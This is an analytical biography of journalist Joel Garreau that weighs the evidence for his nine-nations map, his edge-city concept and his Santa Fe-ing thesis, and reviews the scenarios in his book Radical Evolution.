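# Joel Garreau: from the Washington Post to Arizona State University

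## The Washington Post years and The Nine Nations of North America

Joel Garreau (born 1948) is an American journalist and author who spent much of his career as a reporter and editor at The Washington Post. He is now an emeritus professor at Arizona State University. He is best known for three books. In *The Nine Nations of North America* (1981) he divided the continent into nine regions that cut across state and national borders. *Edge City* (1991) is about the new centres of offices and shops outside old downtowns, and *Radical Evolution* (2005) is about technologies that change human minds and bodies.

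| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By early 1977 | Edits out-of-town news at the Post |
| 4 March 1979 | Publishes his nine-nations article in the Post |
| May 1981 | Publishes *The Nine Nations of North America* |
| September 1981 | Holds the post of assistant national editor |
| 1991 | Publishes *Edge City* |
| 2005 | Publishes *Radical Evolution* |
| 2010 | Joins Arizona State University |

No good source gives the dates he joined or left the Post. The biography on Joel Garreau's website calls him a long-time reporter and editor there but gives no years, and Arizona State University's faculty profile, *Joel Garreau*, is no more exact. The early 1977 start date is an inference from his remark that the 1979 article drew on more than two years of newsroom talk, during which he was the editor at the desk. He may well have arrived earlier.

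The date Garreau left the Post is equally uncertain. Penguin Random House's undated author's note, *Joel Garreau*, describes him as a Post staff writer and a principal in the Edge City Group, so he was probably still at the paper around 1991. Atributos Urbanos' *Joel Garreau*, an undated entry on a Spanish website about cities, says he edited a Post section on "cultural revolution" while teaching at George Mason University. His Arizona appointment in 2010 is not evidence that he left the paper that year.

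Sources differ on Garreau's job title. When Garreau (1981) gave the lecture *The Nine Nations Of North America* at the Midwest Research Institute in Kansas City, the institute billed him as assistant national editor, in charge of the bureaus and the stringers (part-time local correspondents) who sent in out-of-town news. Forty years later, in an interview with Mildner and Barrineau (2021), *Suburbs, Edge Cities and Santa Fe*, he recalled having been "the national editor" in the late 1970s. Both accounts describe much the same duties, but the 1981 billing is better evidence for the title because it dates from when he held the job.

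### From newsroom shorthand to a map

The map came about because too much news caught Garreau's desk unprepared. The news came from bureaus in cities such as Houston and Los Angeles, from hundreds of stringers, and from "drifters", staff writers who travelled the country. In the book's opening chapter, *Preface* (1981), Garreau recalled the reporters saying, "We've got to stop chasing fires." They wanted to know, region by region, what would happen next and how much it would matter.

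The reporters began with the common idea that interstate highways and network television had made the country the same everywhere, but Garreau told his Kansas City audience that this explained nothing. The regions taught in school were little better, since "Midwest" grouped Cleveland with Omaha, two cities with different people, industries and prospects. So the reporters started making up regions that would explain the story they were covering.

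The first was MexAmerica, a "nation within a nation" running from Los Angeles to Houston, where Spanish filled the supermarkets and airwaves and Anglo institutions were struggling to adapt. (Garreau credited two reporters with the idea in the lecture and three in the preface.) Another colleague named the dry, thinly settled mountain West the Empty Quarter, after a desert in Saudi Arabia. The Pacific Northwest's name, Ecotopia, came from a novel by Ernest Callenbach. Lamarsaude and Garreau, who post later news of the book on Garreau's website, list Joel Kotkin of the Post's California bureau among the people who brought it to Garreau's attention. Someone else observed that Miami's future now lay to the south, in the Caribbean.

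Each region's name suggested how people there would react to events, which made the scheme useful for anticipating news. In September 1981, for instance, protesters were about to converge on the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. Garreau placed the plant on the southern edge of Ecotopia, where people distrusted both reactors and growth, and said a low turnout would surprise him much more than a high one. The prevailing estimate was already 10,000 people, so the map helped explain the expected turnout more than predict it.

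The scheme stayed a private code, with borders sketched on cocktail napkins, until Garreau's boss overheard it and suggested an article. Outlook, the Post's Sunday section for argument and ideas, ran it on 4 March 1979. Garreau had written it to provoke and expected angry letters. Letters came "in torrents", but the writers mostly agreed with him and wanted to correct the details. One asked for more of Saskatchewan in the Breadbasket, and another wanted the Islands to reach Daytona. The Minneapolis Star and the St. Petersburg Times put the article on their front pages, and the Guardian serialised it in England. According to Garreau, at least one major newspaper in each of the nine nations reprinted it. A literary agent then persuaded him to write a book. He left the desk, travelled almost 100,000 miles in a little over a year and a half, and interviewed hundreds of people. Houghton Mifflin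 published the book in May 1981.

Garreau told the Kansas City audience that the Post's five-part series on MexAmerica had earned a Pulitzer nomination, and the institute's note on him also credited a team of five reporters, two researchers and a photographer. "Nominated" can mean either that a newspaper entered the work or that a jury chose it as a finalist. Juries now cut more than 2,500 entries a year to three finalists in each category, according to The Pulitzer Prizes' *Administration of the Prizes*. But the organisation first announced finalists in 1980, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, and Garreau said the series came before the 1979 article. If that order is right, there was no public list of finalists for the series to appear on, so it is safest to assume only that the Post entered it.

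### What Garreau meant by a nation

Garreau used "nation" to mean a region of North America with its own economy, culture and outlook, regardless of political borders. In the second chapter of *The Nine Nations of North America* (1981), he described each nation as having a capital, a web of power and influence, a distinctive economy and an emotional hold on its people. Above all, each had a "prism", a shared way of seeing the rest of the continent. In the lecture he borrowed the Quebec sociologist Marcel Rioux's definition of a nation as "the desire of many individuals to do great things together". Garreau argued that people hold a kind of dual citizenship, in the country on their passport and in the place that feels like home, but he was not a secessionist.

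| Nation | Extent and capital | Garreau's description, about 1981 |
|---|---|---|
| New England | The New England states and Atlantic Canada; Boston | Poorest of the nine, past the worst of its decline, proud of being civilised |
| The Foundry | New York to Chicago, Cincinnati to Toronto; Detroit | Industrial, crowded, and the only nation in decline |
| Dixie | The South without South Florida or Northern Virginia; Atlanta | Changing fast and committed to growth |
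| The Islands | South Florida and the Caribbean; Miami | Lives on the drug trade and on commerce with Latin America |
| MexAmerica | Los Angeles to Houston, and northern Mexico; Los Angeles | Booming, dependent on imported water, impatient of limits |
| Ecotopia | Pacific coast from northern California to southern Alaska; San Francisco | Has enough water and wants less growth |
| The Empty Quarter | Mountain West, Alberta and much of the far north; Denver | Rich in energy and minerals, with few people and little political power |
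| The Breadbasket | Great Plains and Canadian prairies; Kansas City | Stable farm economy; new ideas count once people here accept them |
| Quebec | The province; Quebec City | French-speaking, with vast hydroelectric power |

A few places fitted nowhere, among them Manhattan, Hawaii and Washington itself, and Garreau filed them under "aberrations".

Energy was Garreau's best example of what the scheme could explain. When commentators of the 1970s complained that the continent had no energy policy, he answered that it had nine. New England conserved fuel because it was compact and had few resources of its own. Dixie built reactors, which people in Ecotopia thought were mad. People in the Empty Quarter, where distances are long, thought the same of a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. Garreau argued that Congress could not agree even on a standby plan for petrol rationing because no way of handing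 out coupons would spread the hardship fairly across regions with such different needs. The explanation is good, but it requires only that regional interests differ, not that there are nine regions or that their borders run where he put them.

### The line between the Empty Quarter and the Breadbasket

Garreau's method is clear in the border he drew through Montana, Wyoming and Colorado. He argued for it mainly from Colorado, a state he regarded as a surveyor's mistake. Its eastern half is flat farmland and its western half is the Rocky Mountains. The farm protest movement that blocked traffic in Washington with thousands of tractors in the late 1970s began in the wheat fields of eastern Colorado, not in Iowa or Nebraska. Garreau's explanation was that these farmers sent their taxes to Denver, where people wanted to shed the city's reputation as a cowtown and saw its future in the oil, coal,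 uranium and ski slopes to the west.

Garreau drew the line by feel. He was sure that events went differently on either side of it and that there had to be some "factual ridge" underneath. He wrote that he noticed only seven months later that his line followed the edge of heavy federal land ownership. National parks, forests, wildlife refuges, other public land and Indian reservations dominate west of the line, while most land to the east is private.

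The match is some evidence for Garreau's border, since he had not drawn the line to fit the land records, but it is weaker evidence than it first seems. Settlers took the land they could farm and left much of the mountain and dry range in government hands, so a line drawn where wheat farming ends will fall close to the federal boundary. Garreau also had seven months to compare the finished line with other things, which gave him a fair chance of finding something that fit, and this is the only border for which he describes such a match in the preface.

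Other borders were less definite. He drew the one between the Breadbasket and Dixie down a runway at Dallas–Fort Worth airport. Asked about the triangle formed by Dallas, Houston and San Antonio, he said three nations were fighting over it and he was not sure which was winning.

### Testing the map

Garreau wrote that it had unnerved him to discover how few primary data existed to "prove" many of his points. The Census Bureau admitted that it had miscounted Hispanic citizens in 1970. The government map of energy movements that he wanted for the Empty Quarter in 1979 used 1974 figures and showed nothing coming out of Alaska's North Slope. Statistics were compiled by state, with East and West Texas mixed together, and matching them across national borders was more than a single author could do. He also overlaid cultural geographers' maps of such things as religion, sport and music to see what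 combination would yield his nine nations, but none did, because the overlays broke the continent into tiny pieces.

That last failure is real evidence against the map, and Garreau deserves credit for printing it. He responded by changing the standard to whether the map is useful and whether a region, "as bounded and defined, feels right to you". Readers who disliked his borders could draw their own.

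Hardly anything could refute the map by this standard, because agreement counts in its favour and disagreement only produces another map. Garreau also argued that his map showed the near future and the statistics had not caught up. For example, he looked for an astronomical murder rate in Houston because he thought such rapid change ought to produce one. His researcher found that the official figures were not yet out, though news stories reported a 40 per cent rise that summer. Garreau may have been right about Houston. But if missing figures are taken to be merely late, they can't count against the map either, and testing it requires a numerical forecast.

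Before the results of the 1980 census came out, Garreau predicted that the Northeast would lose 11 seats in Congress to the South and West. He told the Kansas City audience that the loss turned out to be 17. He was right about the direction but underestimated the loss by about a third. He corrected the number on the page proofs, so the printed book has 17, and the evidence for the original 11 is his own word. He took the miss as a sign that change was happening even faster than he had expected. The forecast is a weak test of the nine-nations idea because it is about the Northeast, the South and the West, the compass-point regions he had told readers to forget.

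Garreau's use of election results is similarly loose. He said "you could see my map" in the 1976 presidential results, with the three western nations going Republican, four eastern ones going for Jimmy Carter, and the Breadbasket split. But Gerald Ford carried four of the six New England states, as well as Michigan, where the Foundry's capital is. A simple division between West and South describes that election about as well. Garreau conceded that regional differences appeared in the 1980 results only after some adjustment for fringe candidates.

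Market researchers, who had taken up the book enthusiastically, tested it more strictly. The first test was a 1986 study by Kahle, summarised in Muller's *Using Consumers' Value Orientations to Segment the Canadian Marketplace* (1988). Kahle used a large national survey in which American adults had each picked their most important value from a list of nine. The proportions choosing each value differed between the Census Bureau's standard regions but not between Garreau's nations.

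Muller then tested the nations in Canada. In the spring of 1987, interviewers telephoned 1,205 adults in Montreal, Toronto and Vancouver, which represented Quebec, the Foundry and Ecotopia, and asked them to rate the importance of nine values, including security, self-respect and excitement. Muller used half the sample to build a statistical rule for predicting a person's nation from the ratings, and the other half to check it. The rule was right 42.5 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent by chance. It was least accurate for Toronto, where it classified more than half the people as Ecotopians. A rule that only separated French from English Canadians was right 72 per cent of the time, compared with a chance level that Muller put at 60 per cent.

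The second figure overstates how well the French–English rule works. Only about 28 per cent of the sample was French Canadian, so a guesser who answered "English" every time would also have been right about 72 per cent of the time. The more damaging result for Garreau is that Toronto and Vancouver, which he placed in different nations, differed reliably on only one of the nine values, security. Quebec did stand apart, as he had said, but that was already well known. Muller called the study a partial test, limited to big cities and to three of the six nations with Canadian territory. It also measured private values, whereas much of Garreau's argument concerns water, energy and jobs, on which two cities may differ even if their residents hold the same values.

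Reviewers had been kinder. David F. Nolan, in Reason's *A Continent Divided*, called it one of the few books that permanently change how a reader sees the world, but found the writing impressionistic, selective and short of hard facts. Garreau's favourite review, in Montreal's Le Devoir, grudgingly said he was not so bad for an American. Geographers used the map in teaching. Meartz (2014), in *Introduction to The Nine Nations of North America*, called the book a classic but noted complaints that it lacked academic rigour. The regional map in a geography textbook, Macmillan's *Subregions of North America*, is partly based on Garreau's.

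Garreau has kept looking for confirmation of his map. In a 2014 New York Times piece, excerpted in Geography Education's *Nine Nations of North America 30 Years Later* (2016), he wrote that a map "drawn to anticipate the news" had revealed something much deeper. On his website, Lamarsaude and Garreau point to maps of the 2012 and 2016 elections, and to regions that researchers at MIT, AT&T and IBM derived from patterns of mobile-phone contact. They compare the maps by eye, and don't measure how well the borders match or whether another map would match them better.

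A writer for CommonWealth Beacon, a Massachusetts magazine, had divided American politics into ten regions and compared them with Garreau's nine. MexAmerica remained almost intact on the ten-region map, but the Foundry did not, because even in 1981 "Long Island did not belong with Flint, Michigan". Dixie was so big that parts of it fell into four of the ten regions.

Garreau says on his website that the culture wars of this century have brought *Nine Nations* back to prominence. The most recent examples of interest in North America's regional cultures, however, involve a competing book, Colin Woodard's *American Nations* (2011), a history of eleven such cultures. In August 2026, CBS News had Woodard explain the trade feud with Canada in *Explaining the cultural differences throughout North America and the U.S*. On 29 October, his research project, the Nationhood Lab at Salve Regina University,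 published survey results on whether Americans still think they live in a democracy, broken down by his regions.

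## Edge City and Garreau's later views on where people settle

In the 1980s Garreau lived in Fauquier County, Virginia, about an hour west of Washington. His drive to the Post took him past Tysons Corner, where office towers were going up miles from any downtown. After his travels for *The Nine Nations of North America*, he recognised the sight at once as "basically" Houston.

Garreau hated the sprawl he wrote about in *Edge City* (1991). In the book's introduction, "Pioneers, Frontiers, and the Twenty-first Century", he recalled thinking that the only sensible ways to live were in a lively old city neighbourhood or in a remote wood. He had learned that sprawl was wrong and that people put up with it because they had no choice. So he treated it as a newspaper investigation, hoping to find out who was "doing this to us" and perhaps get them indicted.

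The developers surprised Garreau. He told Mildner and Barrineau that developers carried photographs of their buildings in their wallets, the way other people carry pictures of their children. They were building what Americans would pay for, and he came to regard willingness to pay as the most reliable measure of what people want. Americans had moved their homes out of the city after the Second World War and their shops in the 1960s and 1970s, and now their jobs were following. People wanted to live, shop and work wherever they liked, in any combination, and the places that suited them were all where major roads crossed.

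Willingness to pay shows that people preferred these places to the others on offer, but it doesn't explain why those were the choices. Part of the explanation is that bosses and county officials chose the places many workers drove to. *The Laws*, the book's chapter of developers' rules of thumb, describes their incentives. A local government might spend $1.22 on services for every dollar of tax from housing, but at most 32 cents for every dollar from commercial property, so officials had good reason to court offices. Another rule was that when a company moved, the chief executive's commute had to get shorter.

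Tim Ferguson made a similar complaint in Reason's *Living on the Edge*, a review that otherwise praised Garreau for taking middle-class choices seriously. Ferguson wrote that Garreau had neglected taxes. Pacific Telesis, a telephone company, cut its business taxes from $720 a head to 20 cents by moving most of its headquarters staff from San Francisco to suburban San Ramon.

### The five tests and the jobs estimate

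Garreau set out his definition in the first chapter, *The Search for the Future Inside Ourselves*. An edge city is a place that passes five tests:

- It has at least 5 million square feet of office space to let.
- It has at least 600,000 square feet of shops to let, about as much as a fair-sized mall.
- It has more jobs than bedrooms, so its population rises at 9 a.m.
- Local people think of it as one place, where they go for work, shopping and entertainment.
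- Thirty years earlier it was nothing like a city.

Nobody published job totals for places that had no legal boundaries, so Garreau estimated them from office space. Developers allowed 250 square feet for each office worker. By this method, an edge city with the minimum 5 million square feet of office space would have 20,000 office jobs.

Building Design+Construction's *Edge cities* (2010), whose text dates from about 2001, put Tysons' office space at 25 million square feet. The same calculation gives a much larger figure here, 100,000 jobs.

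Both figures are rough. Garreau gave a range of 175 to 350 square feet per worker, depending on the market, which gives about 14,000 to 29,000 jobs for the smallest edge city and 71,000 to 143,000 for Tysons. A survey of Houston firms by the Texas Real Estate Research Center found an average of 298 square feet, though the usable part was close to 250. By 2014, according to Planning magazine, companies were fitting more people into the same space. The method also leaves out shop workers and counts empty offices as full. It is adequate for ranking edge cities against downtowns in 1991, which was Garreau's purpose, but it is a poor guide to how many people work in an edge city today.

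### Why the number of edge cities varies

Garreau told Mildner and Barrineau that the book identified 123 edge cities, almost three times the number of downtowns of comparable size. The first chapter's figure of "more than two hundred" also includes emerging and planned edge cities. The maps that go with *The List*, the chapter that names the places, mark the three kinds with separate symbols. The geographer Matt Rosenberg counts 123 full edge cities and 83 emerging or planned ones, for a total of 206.

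The *Edge City* page of Garreau's website has a later total of 171. Some emerging places had presumably become full edge cities by then, as Garreau expected. In the late 1980s, the Washington region alone went from 13 edge cities to 16 in two years. Another figure in circulation, more than 180, may be a further update, but that is a guess.

Garreau acknowledged that identifying edge cities required judgement. Some were so spread out that they strained the definition, and others were so close together that it was debatable where one ended and the next began. He thought Merrifield, Virginia, where Mobil had its headquarters, deserved consideration even though it was some distance from any major shopping.

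### What the critics found

The Los Angeles Times' short 1991 review, *NONFICTION : EDGE CITY*, found that Garreau's definition of an edge city fit Tysons but failed elsewhere. Near Los Angeles, Garreau had listed El Segundo and Culver City but left out Santa Monica and Manhattan Beach. The reviewer couldn't see that either of the listed cities was more of a centre for jobs, shopping and culture than the two left out.

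Garreau could answer that his tests concern what a place does, not how it looks, and that Santa Monica fails the fifth because it was already a city in 1961. But Culver City had been a film-studio town since the 1920s, and El Segundo grew up around an oil refinery. If Santa Monica fails the fifth test, it is hard to see how those two pass. The objection holds for borderline places on the list, but it barely affects clear cases such as Tysons or Schaumburg, outside Chicago.

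The reviewer also doubted that edge cities were as democratic as Garreau portrayed them, since many had no mayor or council and the developers who founded them effectively ran them. Garreau discussed this problem in his Phoenix chapter, which is about what he called "shadow governments", unelected bodies that do much of a government's work. But he still wrote of edge cities as the creation of free individuals.

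Others thought him too fond of developers. An unsigned text that the blog Architectural World posted in 2008 objected to his "unwavering enthusiasm" for them as cowboy pioneers. "Unwavering" is unfair, since Garreau spent part of a Christmas season asking shoppers in Tysons what they thought of it and printed their answers that it was plastic, sterile, a hodgepodge, and without a soul. The later chapters turn to community and the land, and he finished "guardedly optimistic, but by no means tranquil". Ferguson complained of nearly the opposite, that Garreau listened to more and more critics of suburban life as the book went on. The charge that he favored developers is fairer on the question of why edge cities grew, because he largely accepted the developers' view that they were only meeting demand.

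The most damaging criticism came from Robert Lang, an urban researcher who measured where offices were. Garreau had written that two thirds of all American office space was already in edge cities. In *Office Sprawl*, Lang (2000) used a directory of rental buildings to sort the office space in 13 of the largest markets into four kinds of place. He counted a cluster of 5 million square feet or more as an edge city. He used "edgeless" for space in smaller, scattered clusters outside the downtowns.

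| Share of office space, 1999 (%) | Main downtown | Secondary downtowns | Edge cities | Edgeless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 markets | 37.7 | 6.0 | 19.8 | 36.5 |
| Washington | 28.6 | 12.5 | 27.1 | 31.8 |
| Dallas | 20.5 | 4.5 | 40.3 | 34.6 |
| Detroit | 21.3 | none | 39.5 | 39.2 |
| New York | 56.7 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 29.9 |
| Miami | 13.1 | 4.5 | 16.6 | 65.8 |

Edge cities held a fifth of the space, less than a third of the share Garreau had claimed. They held more than the edgeless areas only in Dallas and Detroit. Even around Washington, where he had formed the idea, they held less.

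The gap may exist because Garreau credited edge cities with every office outside a downtown. Lang remarked that brokers usually compared downtown with everywhere else, and usually found about two thirds of the space outside it, which is also Garreau's figure. Lang's data covered only rented buildings with several tenants, which leaves out government offices and company-owned headquarters, but this is a less likely explanation because Garreau's first test also counts only space for rent.

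Lang expanded the study into a book. In its opening chapter, the Brookings Institution's *Introduction* (2016), he judged Garreau "at least partly right" because edge cities were one of several suburban futures. Garreau had driven past miles of low office parks to reach the towers that stood out. Around Princeton, New Jersey, such offices were spread across more than a thousand square miles with no centre. In *Beyond Edge City*, Lang, Sanchez and Oner (2009) confirmed the pattern in a study of more than 3 billion square feet of offices. These findings are largely compatible with Garreau's definition, but not with his claim that edge cities had become the standard form of American growth.

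### The Edge City Group

Garreau also advised people with a stake in the places he wrote about. *Edge City* listed the Edge City Group in Broad Run, Virginia, as the address for sending him corrections, so the group existed by the time the book came out. Penguin Random House describes the group's purpose as "making better communities out of Edge Cities nationwide".

His website names some of those who sought him out: Prudential, J.P. Morgan, pension funds, Japanese investors, the American Institute of Architects, and local organizations such as the Buckhead Coalition in Atlanta. It is unclear which of them paid him, or whether they dealt with him through the group.

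A reporter who is paid to advise investors or developers while covering their business has a conflict of interest. How serious it was in Garreau's case depends on when any paid work began, whether he kept covering development for the Post, and what his editors had agreed to. None of this is clear, nor is it clear whether anyone challenged him about it at the time.

### The Santa Fe-ing argument

Garreau later decided that something else was overtaking edge cities. He started from an argument in the Detroit chapter of *Edge City* that the most advanced transport of the day shapes every city. Wagons and sailing ships produced Boston, railways produced Chicago, and cars produced Los Angeles, with its many centres. Passenger jets let Houston and Atlanta grow large in places that had been inconvenient. The car, the jet and the corporate computer together produced edge cities.

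In *Face-to-Face Places*, an article for a real-estate journal, Garreau treated the networked computer as the newest form of transport. It brings goods and work to people, so they no longer have to live near shops or an office. But it can't supply a chance conversation at the office printer, or the trust that people build by meeting. He argued that face-to-face contact therefore becomes scarce and is the only remaining reason for cities. In New Geography's *Santa Fe-ing of the World*, he wrote more bluntly that places bad at providing this contact "will die".

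How far away people can live depends on how often they need to meet. Someone who needs company two days a week might choose the mountains or the coast, and someone who needs it three days a month might choose the Caribbean. Garreau named the trend after Santa Fe, New Mexico, which was far from any big city and then had about 62,000 people, a famous opera and good restaurants. Companies had already used mainframes and toll-free lines to put their headquarters, factories and call centres wherever each worked best. Cheap computers would give individuals the same freedom.

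Garreau's argument is weak where it moves from the scarcity of face-to-face contact to the growth of small towns. If meeting people becomes more valuable, the result could just as well be a boom in Manhattan, because a big city has more people to meet. Big cities also offer specialist hospitals and a choice of employers, which matters to couples who both need work.

His main evidence was a table of the 20 metropolitan areas where house prices had risen fastest in the year to September 2007. Wenatchee, Washington, came first with 25.6 per cent. It is a sunny ski town within driving distance of Seattle, and software workers who had gone there for weekends were staying. Garreau wrote that the list "confirms" his hypothesis, but it leaves out Santa Fe and includes Gulfport–Biloxi, where Hurricane Katrina had wrecked the housing two years earlier. It also includes El Paso, Baton Rouge and Scranton,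 which are not mountain retreats. Prices also swing more in small markets than in large ones, so small places will take many of the top spots on such a list in most years.

When Garreau repeated the argument in the Post in 2011, a former Santa Fe resident replied in *Joel Garreau's Disconnect with Reality* (2011), on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money. The blogger wrote that ordinary people could not afford Santa Fe and were moving to places like Round Rock, Texas. Many of the workers who kept Santa Fe running had to live outside it. Garreau had conceded that people with money would move first, but he expected the middle and working classes to follow as technology got cheaper. Cheaper computers do not lower house prices, though, and the rising prices he took as proof of the trend keep most people from joining it.

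### How the argument has held up

The pandemic gave the argument its best test by sending office workers home. Many later split their week between home and the office. By Garreau's reasoning about distance, people who go in two or three days a week can live farther out but must still be within driving distance. That favours outer suburbs and weekend towns over places as remote as Santa Fe. South Jordan, Utah, one of the examples he gave Mildner and Barrineau in 2021, is a suburb of Salt Lake City.

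This report leaves open whether small, scenic places outgrew big cities in 2025 and 2026. Answering that would require comparing migration and job figures for towns chosen in advance with those for other small towns, because picking the most expensive towns will always seem to confirm the idea.

Empty offices are weak evidence too. On his website, Garreau links to a report of collapsing office markets under a heading in which he blames places "Not Good For F2F" (face-to-face contact). But remote work would empty offices in any kind of place. Vacancies would support him only if they were clearly lower in walkable centres than in office parks with buildings of similar age and rent.

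The narrower claim that people will pay for places where they can meet has better support. In October 2025 the Weitzman School of Design (2025) announced a book by the planner Jonathan Barnett, who describes investors returning to centres with safe, attractive streets. His examples include old downtowns and edge cities, so they support Garreau on the value of meeting in person but not on the move to remote towns.

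Local officials, developers and landowners have been trying to turn Tysons into that kind of centre. According to *Re-planning an edge city*, businesses still found Tysons attractive when these groups, expecting a decline, drew up a long-term plan to make it a "real" city. The Washington Metro reached it in 2014, although Tysons had too little space to justify a rail line under the rules of thumb in *The Laws*. By those rules, 10 million square feet of space produces 40,000 trips a day, of which at most 12 per cent, or 4,800, will be by rail. A heavy-rail line needs 15,000 riders a day to be worth its cost, which takes just over 31 million square feet. Tysons had 25 million in about 2001, enough for 12,000 riders. The planners were betting that denser building and new housing near the stations would bring in enough additional riders.

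Most other edge cities have plans of this sort. Jennifer Day and three colleagues scored planning documents for 117 of Garreau's original 123 on ten measures, including walkability and housing, with up to four points for each. The American Planning Association's *Revisiting the Edge City, 30 Years On* (2022) reports that the plans were strong on walking, which few people oppose, and weak on reducing dependence on cars. The researchers thought some edge cities had good prospects of becoming new downtowns and doubted the long-term future of others. However, the scores measured plans rather than results, and many edge cities have little control over the motorways and regional housing markets they depend on.

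## Scenario planning and Radical Evolution

Garreau had drawn his nine-nations map to anticipate the news. For *Radical Evolution* (2005), he used scenario planning, a more formal method of preparing for several plausible, internally consistent futures instead of forecasting one. He belonged to the Global Business Network (GBN), a consultancy that specialised in it.

### From Shell to GBN

In *The man who saw the future*, published in strategy+business, Art Kleiner traces scenario planning to Herman Kahn, a RAND Corporation analyst who in the late 1940s told short stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. Leo Rosten, one of Kahn's Hollywood friends, suggested calling the stories "scenarios".

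Pierre Wack and Ted Newland turned the stories into a business tool at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. In 1972 they warned its managers that the price of oil could jump from $2 a barrel to as much as $10. It reached $13 by 1975, and Shell, which had already started cutting waste, came through the crisis better than most of its rivals.

A scenario exercise starts with research into current trends. The planners separate the predictable trends from the uncertain ones, pick the uncertainties that matter most, and write contrasting stories about how those could turn out. They work through what each story would mean for the client, then start again with what they have learned. They can also list early signs that would show which story was coming true.

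The hard part is getting people to take the unwelcome story seriously. Kleiner once ran an exercise for an internet provider during the dot-com boom. In three of its four futures, success came easily. In the fourth, which the group called "Gruel", investors stopped funding internet companies. Kleiner couldn't get his clients to dwell on Gruel, and the company did not survive.

Two of GBN's founders, Peter Schwartz and Napier Collyns, were former Shell planners. According to doc.surf's *Global Business Network*, they founded it with Stewart Brand, Jay Ogilvy and Lawrence Wilkinson in Berkeley, California, in 1987. Besides its own consultants, GBN had more than a hundred outside members. The Irish Times' *What is GBN?* lists the musician Brian Eno, the novelist William Gibson and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler among them. Cambias (2012), in *Radical Evolution, by Joel Garreau*, called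 GBN a cross between the Bavarian Illuminati and the Justice League. GBN became part of the Monitor Group, a larger consultancy, in 2000, and Deloitte later bought Monitor.

Garreau was a GBN member, according to an author's note on the bookseller Fishpond's website. There is no good source for when he joined, whether GBN paid him or which projects he worked on. His connections there helped promote the book. The advance praise on Penguin Random House's website includes tributes from Brand, from Kevin Kelly, a Wired editor who was also a GBN member, and from the environmental writer Bill McKibben, who appears in the book. These endorsements are weak evidence of how disinterested readers received the book.

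### The Garreau Group

Garreau also sells scenario planning. Edge, a website that publishes scientists and writers, describes the Garreau Group as a network of his best sources. According to its *Consulting* page, the group matches each client with the right person in the network. The clients it names include Ford, IBM, Coca-Cola, the city of Rotterdam and Steven Spielberg. Most want a speech, but some want a scenario workshop, which takes at least two days.

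Two days is very short by Shell's standards. At a 2002 reunion of Shell's planners, Collyns complained that a method built on years of research had been reduced to a workshop of three or four days, after which people went back to business as usual. A two-day session can widen a discussion, but it can't reproduce the work behind Shell's oil warning unless someone does most of the research beforehand.

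### The Curve and the telekinetic monkey

The book follows four fields that Garreau calls the GRIN technologies: genetics, robotics, information technology and nanotechnology. Computing power had been doubling at short, regular intervals for decades, and he thought the other three fields were starting to improve in the same way because they depend on computers. He calls this exponential improvement The Curve.

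To show how fast The Curve might carry people, Garreau passed on an estimate that the last twenty years are a guide to only the next eight. "By the same arithmetic", he wrote, the last fifty are perhaps a guide to the next fourteen. The two figures don't fit the same exponential curve. If the pace of change doubles every ten years, the next eight years would bring about as much change as the last twenty. But the next ten would bring as much as all of earlier history, so matching the last fifty years would take a little under ten years, not fourteen. Garreau attributed the figures to unnamed guessers, and they are best read as illustrations.

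His reporting from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, is much more concrete. The book's second chapter, "Be All You Can Be," profiles Michael Goldblatt, who ran the agency's Defense Sciences Office. Goldblatt wanted soldiers with no physical or mental limitations. His daughter, Gina, used a wheelchair because of cerebral palsy, and he hoped the same research would let her walk.

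The work that most excited Goldblatt involved an owl monkey named Belle at Duke University. Belle had learned to earn a drop of juice by moving a joystick towards whichever light came on. Researchers placed hair-thin probes beside single neurons in the part of her brain that plans movement, and computers translated the signals into commands for two robotic arms, one of them 600 miles away at MIT. When the researchers disconnected the joystick, Belle went on playing, and both robotic arms moved as her own arm would have. The achievement was in recording and decoding her brain signals, though Garreau called her "telekinetic".

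Garreau wrote that, given a choice between opening with the monkey and opening with Gina, "you have to lead with the bright young woman every time". Charles T. Rubin, a political scientist who reviewed the book in The New Atlantis in early 2006, objected to this kind of opening. He argued that stories about disabled people win sympathy for treatment, which writers then transfer to enhancing healthy people. At DARPA, though, treatment and enhancement were the same project. Goldblatt, Gina's father, ran an office that aimed to produce better soldiers.

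### Three scenarios, and a fourth that is missing

| Scenario | Main thinker | What happens | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaven | Ray Kurzweil, inventor | Technology conquers disease, poverty and perhaps death, and something grander replaces humanity | Within two generations |
| Hell | Bill Joy, co-founder of Sun Microsystems | Accident or misuse brings humanity to a catastrophic end | Within about 25 years |
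| Prevail | Jaron Lanier, virtual-reality pioneer | People steer technology in unpredictable ways, with many reverses | No date |

Joy had argued in Wired in 2000 that researchers should give up some lines of work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because they threatened human survival. Kurzweil expected the same technologies to bring enormous benefits. Garreau saw that the two stories share the assumption that technology drives history and people have little control over it.

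Lanier rejects that assumption. In the book's sixth chapter, "Prevail", Garreau describes Lanier's position as the third point of a triangle, not a compromise between the other two. Lanier cares about what he calls a ramp of connection between people, which began with speech and continued through writing and drama. He thought shared virtual worlds were the next step because people can make whatever they imagine in them without being alone. His model is the giant cuttlefish, which communicates by displaying moving patterns on its skin. He imagined people someday sharing thoughts as directly.

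The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained in Scientific American's *The Future of Humankind* that Garreau had not separated his scenarios carefully. *Radical Evolution* also has a "Curve Scenario" and a "Singularity Scenario", in which machines more intelligent than people improve themselves beyond human comprehension. These look more like stages on the way to Heaven or Hell than alternatives to them. Bostrom added that the Hell chapter groups Joy, who feared human extinction, with the bioethicist Leon Kass, who feared a loss of human dignity.

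The warning signs are weak too. One sign of Heaven was the phrase "The Singularity" entering common use. It has, but that shows only that people talk about the idea. One sign of Hell was almost unimaginably bad things destroying large parts of the human race, which would appear too late to serve as a warning.

Garreau's stories depend on two uncertainties, whether people can steer technology and whether things turn out well. These allow four stories, but he developed only three. He left out a future in which people keep control, get the technologies they want, and make life worse.

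Rubin identified the same gap with a different argument. In Garreau's Hell scenario the technologies fail or escape control, and in his Heaven scenario they succeed. Rubin wrote that Garreau had paid "scant attention" to the chance that success could be hellish, and that by the end he plainly favored enhancement.

Garreau replied in the journal's spring 2006 letters section. He said he was a reporter with no side to take, and that many readers already found his Heaven scarier than his Hell. He challenged critics of enhancement to describe a future they wanted that an open-minded person would find attractive and achievable. He said he had not yet heard an argument that made him want to live where "human imagination were so entirely blocked".

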